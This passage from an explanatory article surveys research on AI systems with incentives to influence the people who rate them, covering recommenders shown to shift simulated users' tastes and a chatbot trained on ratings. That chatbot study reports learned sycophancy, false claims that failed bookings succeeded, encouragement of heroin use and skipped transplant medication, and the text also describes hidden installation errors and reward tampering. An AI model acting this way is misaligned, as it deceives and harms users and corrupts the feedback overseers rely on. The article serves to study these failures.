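# Incentives to influence the judge: AI systems that pursue approval compared with systems that pursue what people want

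## Approval targets, intent targets and what counts as an incentive to influence the judge

An AI system has an incentive to influence its judge when it can do better on its own target by changing the person who evaluates it. This is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people want. People's preferences change over years and sometimes within hours, and the systems that serve them are one cause. Most alignment methods ignore these changes and treat what a person wants as a fixed quantity that the designer measures and the system then pursues.

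*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) opens with an example. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order her fast food. The assistant must either override what Alice is asking for now or abandon a commitment she made for exactly this moment.

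The problem gets worse when the assistant can change what will satisfy Alice. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned in training that soothing her worries about health brings more satisfaction than urging her to eat well. It soothes her, and she goes back to eating as she likes and ends up sincerely content. When she made the original request, she might have found this result horrifying.

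### Two targets and three ways to gain

The judge here is the person whose evaluation a system trains on or aims at, or a learned stand-in for that person. An approval target is the goal of getting a favourable evaluation from the judge, whether the judge gives it or a model predicts it. An intent target is the goal of achieving what the person wants, whether or not she notices or approves. If the assistant finds a healthier supplier for the lunches Alice already orders and she never learns of it, it has served an intent target but not an approval target. If it passes off a fried dish as a grilled one, her rating goes up even though she didn't get what she wanted.

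Soothing Alice is harder to classify. It raises her approval, but whether it also serves what she wants depends on which wants count: those she had when she asked, has now, will have after months with the assistant, or would have if she were calm and fully informed. "Do what Alice wants" is therefore an incomplete target until someone specifies which of these it means. Philosophers have long favoured idealised judges of the last sort, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can put a real person into such a state, or infer what they would want in it from the feedback people ordinarily give. A common choice in practice is to infer the user's present preferences and keep to them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) lists this kind of personalisation among the ways alignment methods treat people as unchanging.

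A system can gain a better evaluation by pleasing the judge, by misleading her or by changing what she wants. Pleasing her means fitting the output to views she already holds, without changing her beliefs or what she wants. For example, Alice thinks her diet is fine, and the assistant agrees. In chatbots this is called sycophancy, which *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes as choosing replies that match a user's beliefs over replies that are true. Misleading her means altering her beliefs or her evidence, as with the fried dish. Changing what she wants means altering what she would choose even if she knew the facts. *REALab* (Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a simulation framework for studying how systems interfere with their own feedback, gives the example of an assistant that makes its user dependent on addictive games. The user's preferences become easier to predict and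 so easier to satisfy, and the ratings rise.

An intent target, unlike an approval target, gives a system no direct reason to flatter or deceive, because a person's false belief that dinner was grilled does not mean it was grilled. But changing what people want can make an intent target easier to hit, if the target depends on wants the system can influence. In practice, the boundary between beliefs and wants is blurred. An assistant that persuades Alice that fast food is harmless has changed a belief, and now she wants the burger. Carroll and colleagues group preferences, beliefs and emotions together as a cognitive state because methods that learn from human feedback cannot separate them. They add that a mere change of belief should not, ideally, count as a change in what a person values.

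### What training on approval establishes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train chatbots on approval. People see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a reward model to predict these choices. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person picks answer A over answer B with probability exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)), where r is the reward model's score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot by trial and error towards answers that score higher. The procedure does not record why a person preferred an answer. People do not choose as the formula assumes, so the scores reflect their biases, moods and gaps in knowledge as well as their preferences. Carroll and colleagues argue that, without special measures, such training may lead a model to win raters over by flattering them, sounding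 authoritative or hiding information.

RLHF therefore trains on an approval target, but the finished chatbot does not necessarily have approval as its goal. Training selects behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour on the training examples. A model that seeks high ratings, a model that seeks to help and a model with many habits but no goal will all give the same answers wherever the raters judged well. Their answers differ only where the judge's verdict and the person's interest diverge, so a developer who has looked only at ordinary cases has no evidence about which model she has.

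Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use two terms from earlier work to separate what training rewards from what a model pursues. Outer alignment concerns whether the training process rewards the right thing, and inner alignment concerns whether the learned model pursues what the process rewards. They analyze only outer alignment. MONA, a training method from Google DeepMind, removes one kind of incentive to exploit the evaluator, but its designers warn that this does not guarantee a well-behaved model, because a model that has acquired a "character" may pursue schemes that its reinforcement learning never directly encouraged. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, draw the same distinction formally. Intention concerns the reasons for which an agent chose its policy, while an incentive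 concerns what the best possible policies would gain.

The claims about incentives that follow are, in this sense, claims about targets. Applying them to a particular system requires evidence of how that system behaves. Everitt and colleagues note in the reward-tampering paper that the incentive matters most for systems capable enough to exploit it, but they leave open whether exploiting it requires sophisticated causal reasoning. A chatbot can learn to flatter without such reasoning, just as it can learn grammar.

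### A path from the decision to the score

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for incentives that needs only a diagram of what causes what. This causal influence diagram has a node for the system's decision, a node for its utility (the quantity it maximises) and nodes for the relevant parts of the world, with arrows from causes to effects. The diagram allows an incentive to control a variable X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility.

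The definition behind this criterion compares two quantities. Take an optimal policy, meaning a rule for choosing that yields the highest expected utility. Let everything run as it would under that policy, except that X takes the value it would have had if the system had made some other decision, d. Write U for the ordinary utility and U_{X_d} for the utility with X altered in this way. An instrumental control incentive exists on X if, for every optimal policy,

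E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U],

given what the system knows when it decides. Their main illustration is a recommender that chooses posts and earns clicks. Here U_{X_d} stands for the clicks that the usual posts would get from a user whose opinions had developed as if she had seen the posts d. The change reaches the clicks through her opinions and by no other way, which is how the definition isolates the opinions as a lever.

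If no path leads from the decision to X, changing the decision doesn't change X. If no path leads from X to the utility, changing X doesn't change the utility. In both cases the two expectations are equal, so there is no incentive. For the other half of the proof, Everitt and colleagues show that for any diagram with an unbroken path from the decision through X to the utility, there are numerical relationships between the variables that make the expectations differ.

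That second half establishes only that an incentive is possible given the diagram. The actual numbers may still rule it out, because an arrow can run from one variable to another even when the second doesn't depend on the first. The reward-tampering paper concludes that a diagram can prove the absence of such an incentive but never its presence. A diagram also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and its accuracy depends on how well the designer knows the causes.

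In the recommender, the posts affect the user's later opinions, which in turn affect her clicks. If emotional users click more predictably, the system may benefit from stirring emotion. It would also benefit from choosing the opinions she arrived with, but its decisions can't affect those. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user as she originally was, so that her later opinions no longer affect the reward. This works only if the predictions concern the original user and exclude the effects of earlier posts. One way for designers to achieve this is to train the model on posts shown one at a time.

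### Change measured against doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues model a person whose preferences can change. Their model contains a state of the world s, a cognitive state of the person θ, and actions a. A transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the joint probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state, so the system's actions can influence both. Standard reinforcement learning has a single reward function, but this model has one for each cognitive state, R_θ(s, a, s′). The same burger might score −10 under Alice's θ when she asked for help and +5 under her θ when she is hungry. To define a single objective, a designer has to choose which θ scores each step. A real-time objective uses the person's cognitive state at that step, an initial objective uses their cognitive state at the start, and a final objective uses their cognitive state at the end to score every step.

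The baseline for defining influence is a policy of inaction, under which the system does nothing at every step. This policy gives a probability distribution over whole sequences of the person's cognitive states, θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution. A target creates an incentive to influence her if every policy that is optimal for that target influences her. If even one optimal policy leaves the distribution unchanged, the target creates no such incentive.

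The repaired recommender shows where this parts from the path criterion.

```
Reward for actual clicks
   posts --> user's later opinions --> clicks (utility)
   posts ----------------------------> clicks (utility)

Reward for the clicks the original user would have made
   posts --> predicted clicks (utility)
   posts --> user's later opinions
```

In the lower diagram, changing the user's opinions doesn't affect the system's score, so there is no control incentive. But suppose the original user clicks most on angry posts. The feed with the highest predicted clicks is then an angry feed, and months of it leave her angrier than she would have become without the system. Her added anger doesn't raise the score, so it is a side effect, which the path criterion excludes by design. If no calmer feed scores as high, however, every optimal policy changes her, and Carroll and colleagues' definition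 counts this as an incentive. They give a purer example, in which a system is rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible and random actions happen to change people's states.

Carroll and colleagues concede that earlier authors would not use the word "incentive" for an accidental effect, but answer that when the optimisation succeeds, the person changes whether or not the change was intended. How much the distinction matters depends on how fragile people are. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world stable if unmotivated disturbance is unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens to the right pressure in the right places but survives use as a mallet. They suggest that a person's political beliefs might be stable in this sense, but admit that nobody knows how to prove it. Carroll and colleagues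 reply that many real settings do not look stable, and cite the simulated recommender in Farquhar and colleagues' own paper. The path criterion is better for finding which arrow to cut, but the comparison with inaction is the right one for learning what will happen to Alice.

It is narrower in one respect. Suppose any action would irritate the user and lower her ratings, so that the best policy is to do nothing. Her mood still lies on a path to the score, and a different mood would change the utility, so a control incentive exists. But because the optimal policy is the same as inaction, the system does not influence her.

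The baseline has its own problems. It counts good influence along with bad, so a tutor whose pupil comes to love algebra has influenced her. It also counts preventing a change, so an assistant that keeps Alice interested in healthy eating has influenced her if she would have lost interest when left alone. And inaction is often hard to define. A recommender has to show something, and when Carroll and colleagues model one that chooses between news and clickbait, they take news as the default and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) raises a deeper problem, reviewing psychological evidence that people often assemble preferences on the spot. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though the odds are identical. If asking a person what she wants already helps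 to form the answer, no way of measuring the baseline is quite neutral. The definition is still useful for reasoning about models, where the modeller stipulates what inaction is, but when it is applied to a product, the result depends on the default someone picked.

### Wants that score and wants that act

A person's wants can affect a system's score in two ways. They determine how an outcome is scored, so the system may gain by making her easier to satisfy. They also determine what she does, which affects the outcome itself. A designer can remove the first incentive by scoring outcomes against fixed wants, such as her initial ones, but the system may still gain by changing her wants to influence what she does.

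Carroll and colleagues show both in a cooperative cooking game. A human player and a robot fill pots with onions, fetch plates and deliver soups, each of which takes three onions and one plate. The player cares about the team's score and enjoys some jobs more than others. Her taste for onions is a number θ between 0 and 1, and she gets a bonus of θ for each onion she delivers and 1 − θ for each plate. Doing a job makes her like it more, so θ moves halfway towards 1 after each onion and halfway towards 0 after each plate.

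Suppose the player starts at θ = 0, so she cares only about plates. If the robot's target scores each moment by her taste at that moment, the robot gains by converting her to onions, because a soup offers three onion bonuses and only one plate bonus. It can block her way to the plates until she gives up and comes to like onions. If the scoring is instead fixed at her initial taste, only plates ever earn a bonus, and the robot no longer gains by converting her. But suppose she is about to drop an onion into a pot because it is easy and helps the score. Her θ would jump to ½ and she would spend more of the game on onions, so she would earn less under the fixed scoring. The robot therefore gains by stopping her before she puts the onion down, which preserves her initial taste.

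Farquhar, Carey and Everitt state that leaving people's preferences out of a reward is not enough to remove the incentive to influence them, because preferences interact with the parts of the world that the reward does depend on. The reward-tampering paper describes a close analogue within a single machine, where an agent that judges all future outcomes by its present reward function may still gain by protecting that function from change, since a later version of the function would determine its later actions. To show that an agent has no other reason to touch its reward function, Everitt and colleagues have to assume that the function cannot affect the world directly. That may be reasonable for a number in a computer's memory, but a person's wants constantly affect the world.

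An assistant can stick to Alice's first request and still have a reason to influence her. If every later meal is scored by what she wanted on the day she made that request, the assistant gains nothing by teaching her to be content with burgers. But Alice can walk to a restaurant, and the score falls each time she does, so the assistant gains by keeping her worried about her health, perhaps more worried than her doctor would like. This incentive grows with how much of the outcome depends on her own actions, which is very little for a thermostat and nearly all of it for a diet.

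## A recommender trained on clicks in a simulation of shifting tastes

A causal diagram doesn't show whether a recommender that learns from clicks would learn to change its users' tastes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this in a simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They built artificial users whose tastes they could look up, trained recommenders on them, and scored each recommender's choices by several versions of the same user's tastes.

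### How the simulated users' tastes move

Carroll and colleagues place both tastes and items on a circle. A user's engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between her taste and the item, so a perfect match earns 1, an item at a right angle earns 0 and an item on the far side earns −1. At each step the recommender offers a slate, which is a mix of items from around the circle, and the user picks one. The probability that a user with taste u picks item x is proportional to

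(share of x in the slate) × exp(β u·x),

where u·x is her engagement with the item. The number β measures how reliably she picks what suits her. At zero she would pick blindly from the slate.

Carroll and colleagues made β depend on the user's taste, with a peak of 1 at 80° and a higher peak of 4 at 270°. For an evenly mixed slate, the formula implies an average engagement of about 0.45 per step for a user at 80° and about 0.86 for a user at 270°, so people with tastes near 270° are easier to serve. The users start around 130°, much closer to the lower peak.

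Users' tastes shift because they adapt to what they expect to see. After each slate, a user expects later slates to contain even more of whatever was common in that one. She then considers possible new tastes and is more likely to adopt one with a higher value. The value of a new taste is a weighted average of how well the expected items suit her present taste (weight 0.9) and how well they would suit the new one (weight 0.1). Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences, for convenience. Someone who moves to a town with only one kind of restaurant and comes to like the food behaves in roughly this way.

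The simulation therefore builds in both the recommender's influence on users and the reward for using it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they picked a setting in which a recommender would act on the incentive, and that real settings may differ.

### The same choices scored by different tastes

Carroll and colleagues trained the recommenders by reinforcement learning. The reward at each step was the user's engagement according to her tastes at that step, which makes this a real-time objective. A myopic version counted only the current step, while a long-horizon version gave later steps almost full weight. In their oracle condition, the recommenders trained on the simulated users themselves and were scored using the users' true tastes. The table gives total engagement per run, averaged over 1,000 runs.

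| Tastes used for scoring | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes the recommender induced | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| The user's initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Tastes a random recommender would have left | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum, as published | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon system without a penalty scored highest of the four, at 7.49, when judged by the tastes users had at the time, and an operator who looked only at engagement would deploy it. It reached that score by shifting users' tastes away from 130° and concentrating them near 270°. The myopic system shifted tastes in the same direction, but less strongly.

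The same choices are worth −0.08 when scored by the users' initial tastes. An item at 270° scores about −0.77 for a user at 130°, so a total near zero is consistent with a run that begins with items the users liked and ends with items they would have disliked at the start.

The third row approximates what would have happened without a recommender. The ideal comparison would be a user who could survey all content and choose freely. No such user exists, so Carroll and colleagues use one who sees evenly mixed slates. In the simulation, these users drift from 130° towards 80°, almost directly opposite 270°, so the long-horizon system does even worse by this standard, at −1.09.

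None of the recommender's users would complain because, like Alice with her burgers, they sincerely enjoy what they get. The loss is visible only when what they get is compared with the tastes they used to have or would otherwise have developed.

### What the penalty does and what it costs

The penalty compares the tastes a recommender induces with a course of tastes that the designer is willing to call safe. For any such course, Carroll and colleagues define the distance as

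D = Σ E[u_t·x_t − u_t^safe·x_t],

where x_t is the item the user picked at step t. This is how much more she likes her picks than she would have liked them with the safe tastes. They use two safe courses: her initial tastes, held fixed, and the tastes a random recommender would have left. Subtracting ν₁ times the distance from the initial tastes and ν₂ times the distance from the random-recommender tastes turns the objective into

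(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) × induced score + ν₁ × initial score + ν₂ × random-recommender score.

Carroll and colleagues weight the three scores equally, so they train the penalised system on the sum in the table's bottom row. Its high sum therefore shows mainly that the training worked.

The separate rows are more informative. For the long-horizon system, the penalty raises the score by initial tastes from −0.08 to 6.21 and the score by random-recommender tastes from −1.09 to 4.57. Engagement falls about 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but the penalised system gets less engagement than the plain myopic one, which would matter to a company that depends on engagement.

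The penalty also has a drawback for users, because it applies to any departure from the safe courses, including changes a person would welcome. Carroll and colleagues accept that it will sometimes punish harmless systems. They also warn that using the initial tastes alone would reward a system for keeping people as they are. This happens to some extent even with the mixed objective. The penalised long-horizon system scores 6.21 by initial tastes but only 5.28 by current ones, so the items it shows suit users' earlier tastes better than their present ones. The distance D is then negative, and the penalty term rewards the system for serving tastes that users have partly left behind.

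### Estimating tastes from clicks

Platforms can't directly observe users' tastes, so Carroll and colleagues trained an estimator on what platforms do record, which is the slates they showed and the items people picked. They simulated 10,000 histories of ten steps each and used 7,500 for training. The estimator is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models. It takes a user's history and outputs a probability distribution over her next taste. The choice formula turns this into a prediction of her next pick, and training adjusts the network until the predictions match the picks. The network thus learns to infer tastes that explain users' behaviour, without being given any tastes in training.

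To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers sample a slate of items from it, sample the user's pick from the network's prediction, add both to the history, and repeat. To estimate what a user's tastes would have been under the random recommender, they use one network to infer her initial tastes from her later picks and another to predict her later tastes from those.

The estimator predicted the next taste almost as well as exact calculation with full knowledge of how tastes move. It was much less accurate about the long-horizon system without a penalty, whose true scores were −0.08 by initial tastes and −1.09 by random-recommender tastes. The estimates were 1.28 and 2.05, so an auditor who relied on them would have concluded that the content still suited both earlier and undisturbed tastes. The estimator still ranked the systems correctly, giving the penalised one a sum of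 14.87 and the unpenalised one 8.91. In this environment, it was therefore better for comparing recommenders than for checking whether a single one was acceptable. It was also good enough to train on. A penalised recommender trained only on the learned model scored 15.52 by the users' true tastes, against 3.36 for an unpenalised one trained in the same way.

All of this requires the designer to know how people choose. Carroll and colleagues found that a moderately wrong choice formula did little harm and a worse one did more. They also note that different tastes can explain the same picks. The share of each item in the slate matters because people click what is in front of them. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes an experiment at Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, each group saw more titles from one category, such as unscripted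 shows, in place of other recommendations. The analysis treats this as a change in how noticeable the titles are. If making titles more noticeable is enough to change what people watch, a rise in viewing does not by itself show that tastes have changed.

### Clicks as approval and clicks as evidence

A recommender can treat a click as approval to obtain or as evidence of a want to satisfy. The 2022 simulation suggests that the second approach still leaves an incentive to change users' tastes. The simulation rewarded the system for how well each item matched the user's actual taste at that moment, rather than for the click itself. That is close to rewarding it for giving users what they want, yet the system could still get more reward by shifting their tastes.

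Two earlier studies found the same incentive with other targets. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) considered a recommender that treats clicks purely as data and is scored on how accurately it predicts them. The system can improve its score by predicting people better or by making them more predictable. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their name for a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. This includes changes in who uses the service, so a system can also improve its score by driving away the people it predicts badly.

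Krueger and colleagues distinguish three stages of an incentive. It is present if a behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the algorithm would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the algorithm actually behaves that way. They call an incentive hidden if it is present but not revealed, and they worried that a small change in training could reveal it. They tested this with a game that an agent plays against its own past self. Defecting earns half a point more now, while cooperating adds a full point to the next step's reward. An agent trained only on its immediate reward should defect, and simple learners did.

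Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. The reward was the same, but many learners now cooperated because the outer loop favoured those whose earlier moves had left them in a better position.

The same thing happened in a toy news service, where showing a topic always made readers more interested in it. With the outer loop, predictions became accurate sooner, and readers' interests drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only with learners that were more than 60 per cent accurate. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the simple game but not in the news service.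 A company that trains short-sighted recommenders and keeps whichever version has the best engagement after a month may be running an outer loop without intending to.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, used the simplest approval target, a reward of one point per click. They define user tampering as a recommender changing a user's opinions to get more engagement later. Tampering is learnable if the system can gain by shifting the user's opinions, and a system exploits it if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on opinions. Unlike the inaction baseline, which compares two courses of a person's life, this test compares two policies.

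In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Every user has a probability of clicking on each source. An article from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on their own side later, an effect modelled on studies of polarisation. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. With left-wing users, the recommender used roughly the first quarter of the articles to identify their views. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and in the second half showed them left-wing articles, which they had become more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists could not be polarised in this model, and the recommender showed them what they liked.

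A crude policy that chose the first ten articles at random and then stuck with whichever source had done best earned about as many clicks as the trained one. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept producing the manipulative policy when a safer one was about as good. But the gain from tampering was also small, even in a simulation designed to allow it.

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that remedies for reward tampering do not carry over to this recommender. An agent that tampers with its reward changes the rule that turns outcomes into points. Here a click is always worth one point, but the recommender can influence the user's opinions, which affect which clicks occur. The most promising remedy, from Everitt and colleagues, is to reward the clicks that a model of the original user predicts. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that such a model goes out of date, so someone who became interested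 in politics for her own reasons would still see hardly any political content. The random-recommender term in the 2022 penalty is meant to address this by allowing for changes that would have happened anyway.

### Evidence from real platforms

In all three studies, the researchers wrote the rule by which simulated users' tastes change. The studies show that ordinary learning algorithms can find and use such a rule, but only data from real people can show whether recommenders change them, and by how much.

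The best evidence so far comes from X, formerly Twitter, where users in 2023 could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Among the roughly 1,200 who had been using the chronological feed, those moved to the algorithmic feed became more engaged. Their views on policy and current events also shifted 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on a combined index (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Party identification and hostility between parties did not measurably change, so the study did not find the polarisation that Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated.

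Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithmic feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. In the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than among those who had not. This may also explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found no effect on political attitudes when it replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed. Turning a recommender off does not reveal what its users would have been like without it, because part of its effect remains in the list of accounts they follow. The two groups may also have differed in ways the researchers could not observe, since people on the chronological feed had chosen it.

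The experiment shows that X's algorithm influenced people, but it does not test whether the system had an incentive to do so. The algorithm favoured conservative posts and posts that drew many reactions. Either tendency could shift opinions even if the shift never increased the system's reward. To test for an incentive, researchers would have to randomly assign people to recommenders with different training targets, one rewarded for immediate clicks and the other for engagement over months, and then measure their tastes without using clicks.

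A random recommender is also harder to interpret on a real platform than on a circle. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a large experiment that replaced some users' inferred preferences with random numbers. The posts these users saw were less popular than the control group's, because random numbers do not resemble the preferences of any real audience. Removing personalisation therefore also reduced the popularity of the posts users saw, so any difference between the groups reflects both changes.

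Recommenders can also appear to change tastes when they have only discovered them. Luo, Yao and Zhang studied a campaign on a short-video platform in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026). Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted clips of celebrities urging people to go to bed to a randomly chosen group of users. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75 per cent and overall use by 2.18 per cent, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

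Luo and colleagues explain this by saying that the recommender had shown some users so little celebrity content that it never learned they liked it, and that the campaign supplied the missing data. On this account, the campaign changed the system's estimate of the users' tastes without changing the tastes themselves. The same clicks could also come from people who acquired the taste during the campaign, though Luo and colleagues argue that the pattern across users and types of content favours their explanation over persuasion or novelty. Even if they are right, these users might want other things besides celebrity videos. The campaign was meant to help them sleep, and a recommender that learns from clicks has no record of whether they wanted sleep more than the videos.

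## A chatbot trained on the ratings of simulated users

Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons next to each reply, which give a more direct signal than clicks. These ratings are free to the developer, and training on them can adapt a chatbot to its users and bring them back more often. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chatbot learns from such ratings when some users reward harmful replies. They used simulated users, as the recommender studies did. Unlike a recommender, which can only choose from a list, a chatbot can write anything, so the researchers did not decide in advance how it might win a good rating.

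### Rounds of conversation and rating

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model, wrote about 128,000 opening situations. Another language model played the user in each conversation and rated the replies from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the simulated user gave it, so even odds of a 6 and an 8 counted as a 7.

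In each round, the latest version of the chatbot held a new batch of conversations. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and left out the rest. They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes replies like the good examples more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely. KTO suits rating buttons because it learns from single labelled replies, without needing two answers to the same prompt. Training continued until the ratings levelled off, and the researchers evaluated the version with the highest rating, which a company would probably choose.

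The chatbot's replies vary at random, and KTO reinforces the variations that users rate well, so the procedure involves no planning. The best-rated replies often went directly against the model's safety training, so Williams and colleagues were surprised to see harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

| Setting | What earned a high rating | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit | Almost no harmful replies | Encourages the habit, in up to 100 per cent of conversations on the most harmful topics |
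| Booking help | No mention of a failed booking | Usually reports the error | Claims success, discourages the booking or ignores the error |
| Advice on actions | A pleasant experience after a risky act | Some harmful advice | Users take the risky action much more often |
| Political questions | Agreement | Often agrees already | Agrees with even the most extreme views |

### Pleasing, misleading and changing what the user does

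In therapy conversations and political questions, the chatbot mostly learned to please the user. One simulated user, a chef who had promised his wife to stay off heroin after an overdose, asked about taking some before a food critic's visit. The trained chatbot called it a great idea. Another user asked whether violence is sometimes necessary in politics, and the chatbot agreed and praised Stalin. Each conversation ended after one reply and one rating, so the chatbot gained by endorsing what the user was already leaning towards and could not gain from any later change in what the user wanted. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks of harmful habits, which could give a real person false beliefs.

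When users asked for help with bookings, the chatbot misled them. It tried to reserve a table or a ticket with a software tool, which always returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to rate the chatbot poorly when it mentioned the error. After training, it told a couple planning their anniversary that it had reserved their table, even though the error message included an instruction not to give false information. In other conversations, it questioned whether the user really wanted to go, or kept asking for details as if nothing had failed.

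The users who asked for advice on an action had not decided whether to take it. One, a transplant patient, wondered whether to skip a day's dose of the medicine that stops his body rejecting the organ. The trained chatbot encouraged him to skip it. He did, and came back to say how free he felt. The conversation's score included the rating he gave then, so the chatbot could raise the score by changing what he did. In a causal influence diagram, a path runs from the advice through the user's action and mood to the score.

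That path depends on the assumption that the harmful action always leads to a pleasant experience, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. A real person who tries online gambling may lose money before the next message. As with the simulated recommenders, the result doesn't show how often such a path exists outside the simulation.

Harmful behaviour also rose in three Gemma-2 models from Google, the largest more than three times the size of Llama-3-8B. A method that trained only on the best conversations gave similar results more slowly. The researchers also tried training over longer conversations, of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm rose little beyond the level for one or two steps. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about long horizons, where the simulated recommender had the most to gain from changing tastes.

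### When the judge sees only part of what happened

The booking user could not see the error, and this is enough to produce deception even if she rates perfectly sensibly. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns from such a judge. Let s be the whole course of events and G(s) its true value to her. She sees only an observation o(s), from which she forms a belief B(s′ | o(s)) about what happened. To her, the events appear to be worth

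G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) G(s′),

summed over every course of events s′ that she considers possible. Suppose she compares outcomes by their apparent value, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and the same events always produce the same observation. Then RLHF with unlimited data learns G_obs and trains the system to maximise it. Her overestimate of any course of events is

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)).

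Lang and colleagues compare the trained policy with one that is truly best for her. The trained policy shows deceptive inflation if it meets two conditions:

- its average overestimate is higher than the best policy's
- its average apparent value is higher than the best policy's.

The first condition means the judge overestimates the result more than she otherwise would have. The second means the policy scores better by the standard it was trained on.

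In one example, an assistant installs two pieces of software while the user reads only a log. For the second piece, the assistant can show any errors, suppress them or skip the installation. If the log doesn't mention the second piece, the user thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install it. RLHF trained the assistant to suppress errors, and the user overestimated the result by 1.5 points on average.

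Lang and colleagues' results are consistent with a hidden failure being worth 6 points less than no attempt. If the user thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean either one, she marks it down by only 3 points, so her estimate is 3 points too high after a hidden failure. Half of the installations fail, so the average overestimate is 1.5 points. If a visible error were worth 5 points less than no attempt, hiding it would look 2 points better to her but actually be 1 point worse. The best policy in this example produces no overestimate, so both conditions hold.

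Suppose instead that the user is more suspicious and thinks a silent log means a hidden failure nine times in ten. Suppose also that the second installation will probably fail, so skipping it is best. If the assistant skips it, she underestimates the result by 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 points. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to attempt the installation and let her see the errors. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, because the policy reduces the judge's underestimate but leaves her with a worse result. They prove that when the policy with the highest apparent value differs from the one with the highest true value, the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

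Modelling the judge's beliefs can help. Given the correct model of what the user believed, the learning algorithm found the best action in three of four test cases, but it still hid errors in the case with even odds. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the algorithm cannot learn from the user's feedback how much she minds the suppression.

The system doesn't need to understand the judge to do any of this. In episode 33 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, co-author Scott Emmons says the definition deliberately leaves out any claim that the agent can model or exploit the human's beliefs. A policy counts as deceptive if trial and error led it to behaviour that makes the person's beliefs less accurate and helps bring about the outcome it pursues. He compares it to a child who sweeps the dirt under the sofa because they want to go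 out and play.

The theory covers only part of what Williams and colleagues found. Lang and colleagues assume that the system affects what the judge sees only through the state of the world, and they leave aside systems that report on their own work. Their theory covers the booking lie only if the chatbot's message counts as part of that state. Their judge also has fixed wants and no moods, so the theory doesn't describe the transplant patient, whose rating rose because of what he did and felt. The chef could see the entire reply he was rating, so missing information doesn't explain why his rating was a poor guide to his interests.

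### Users who are rare but recognisable

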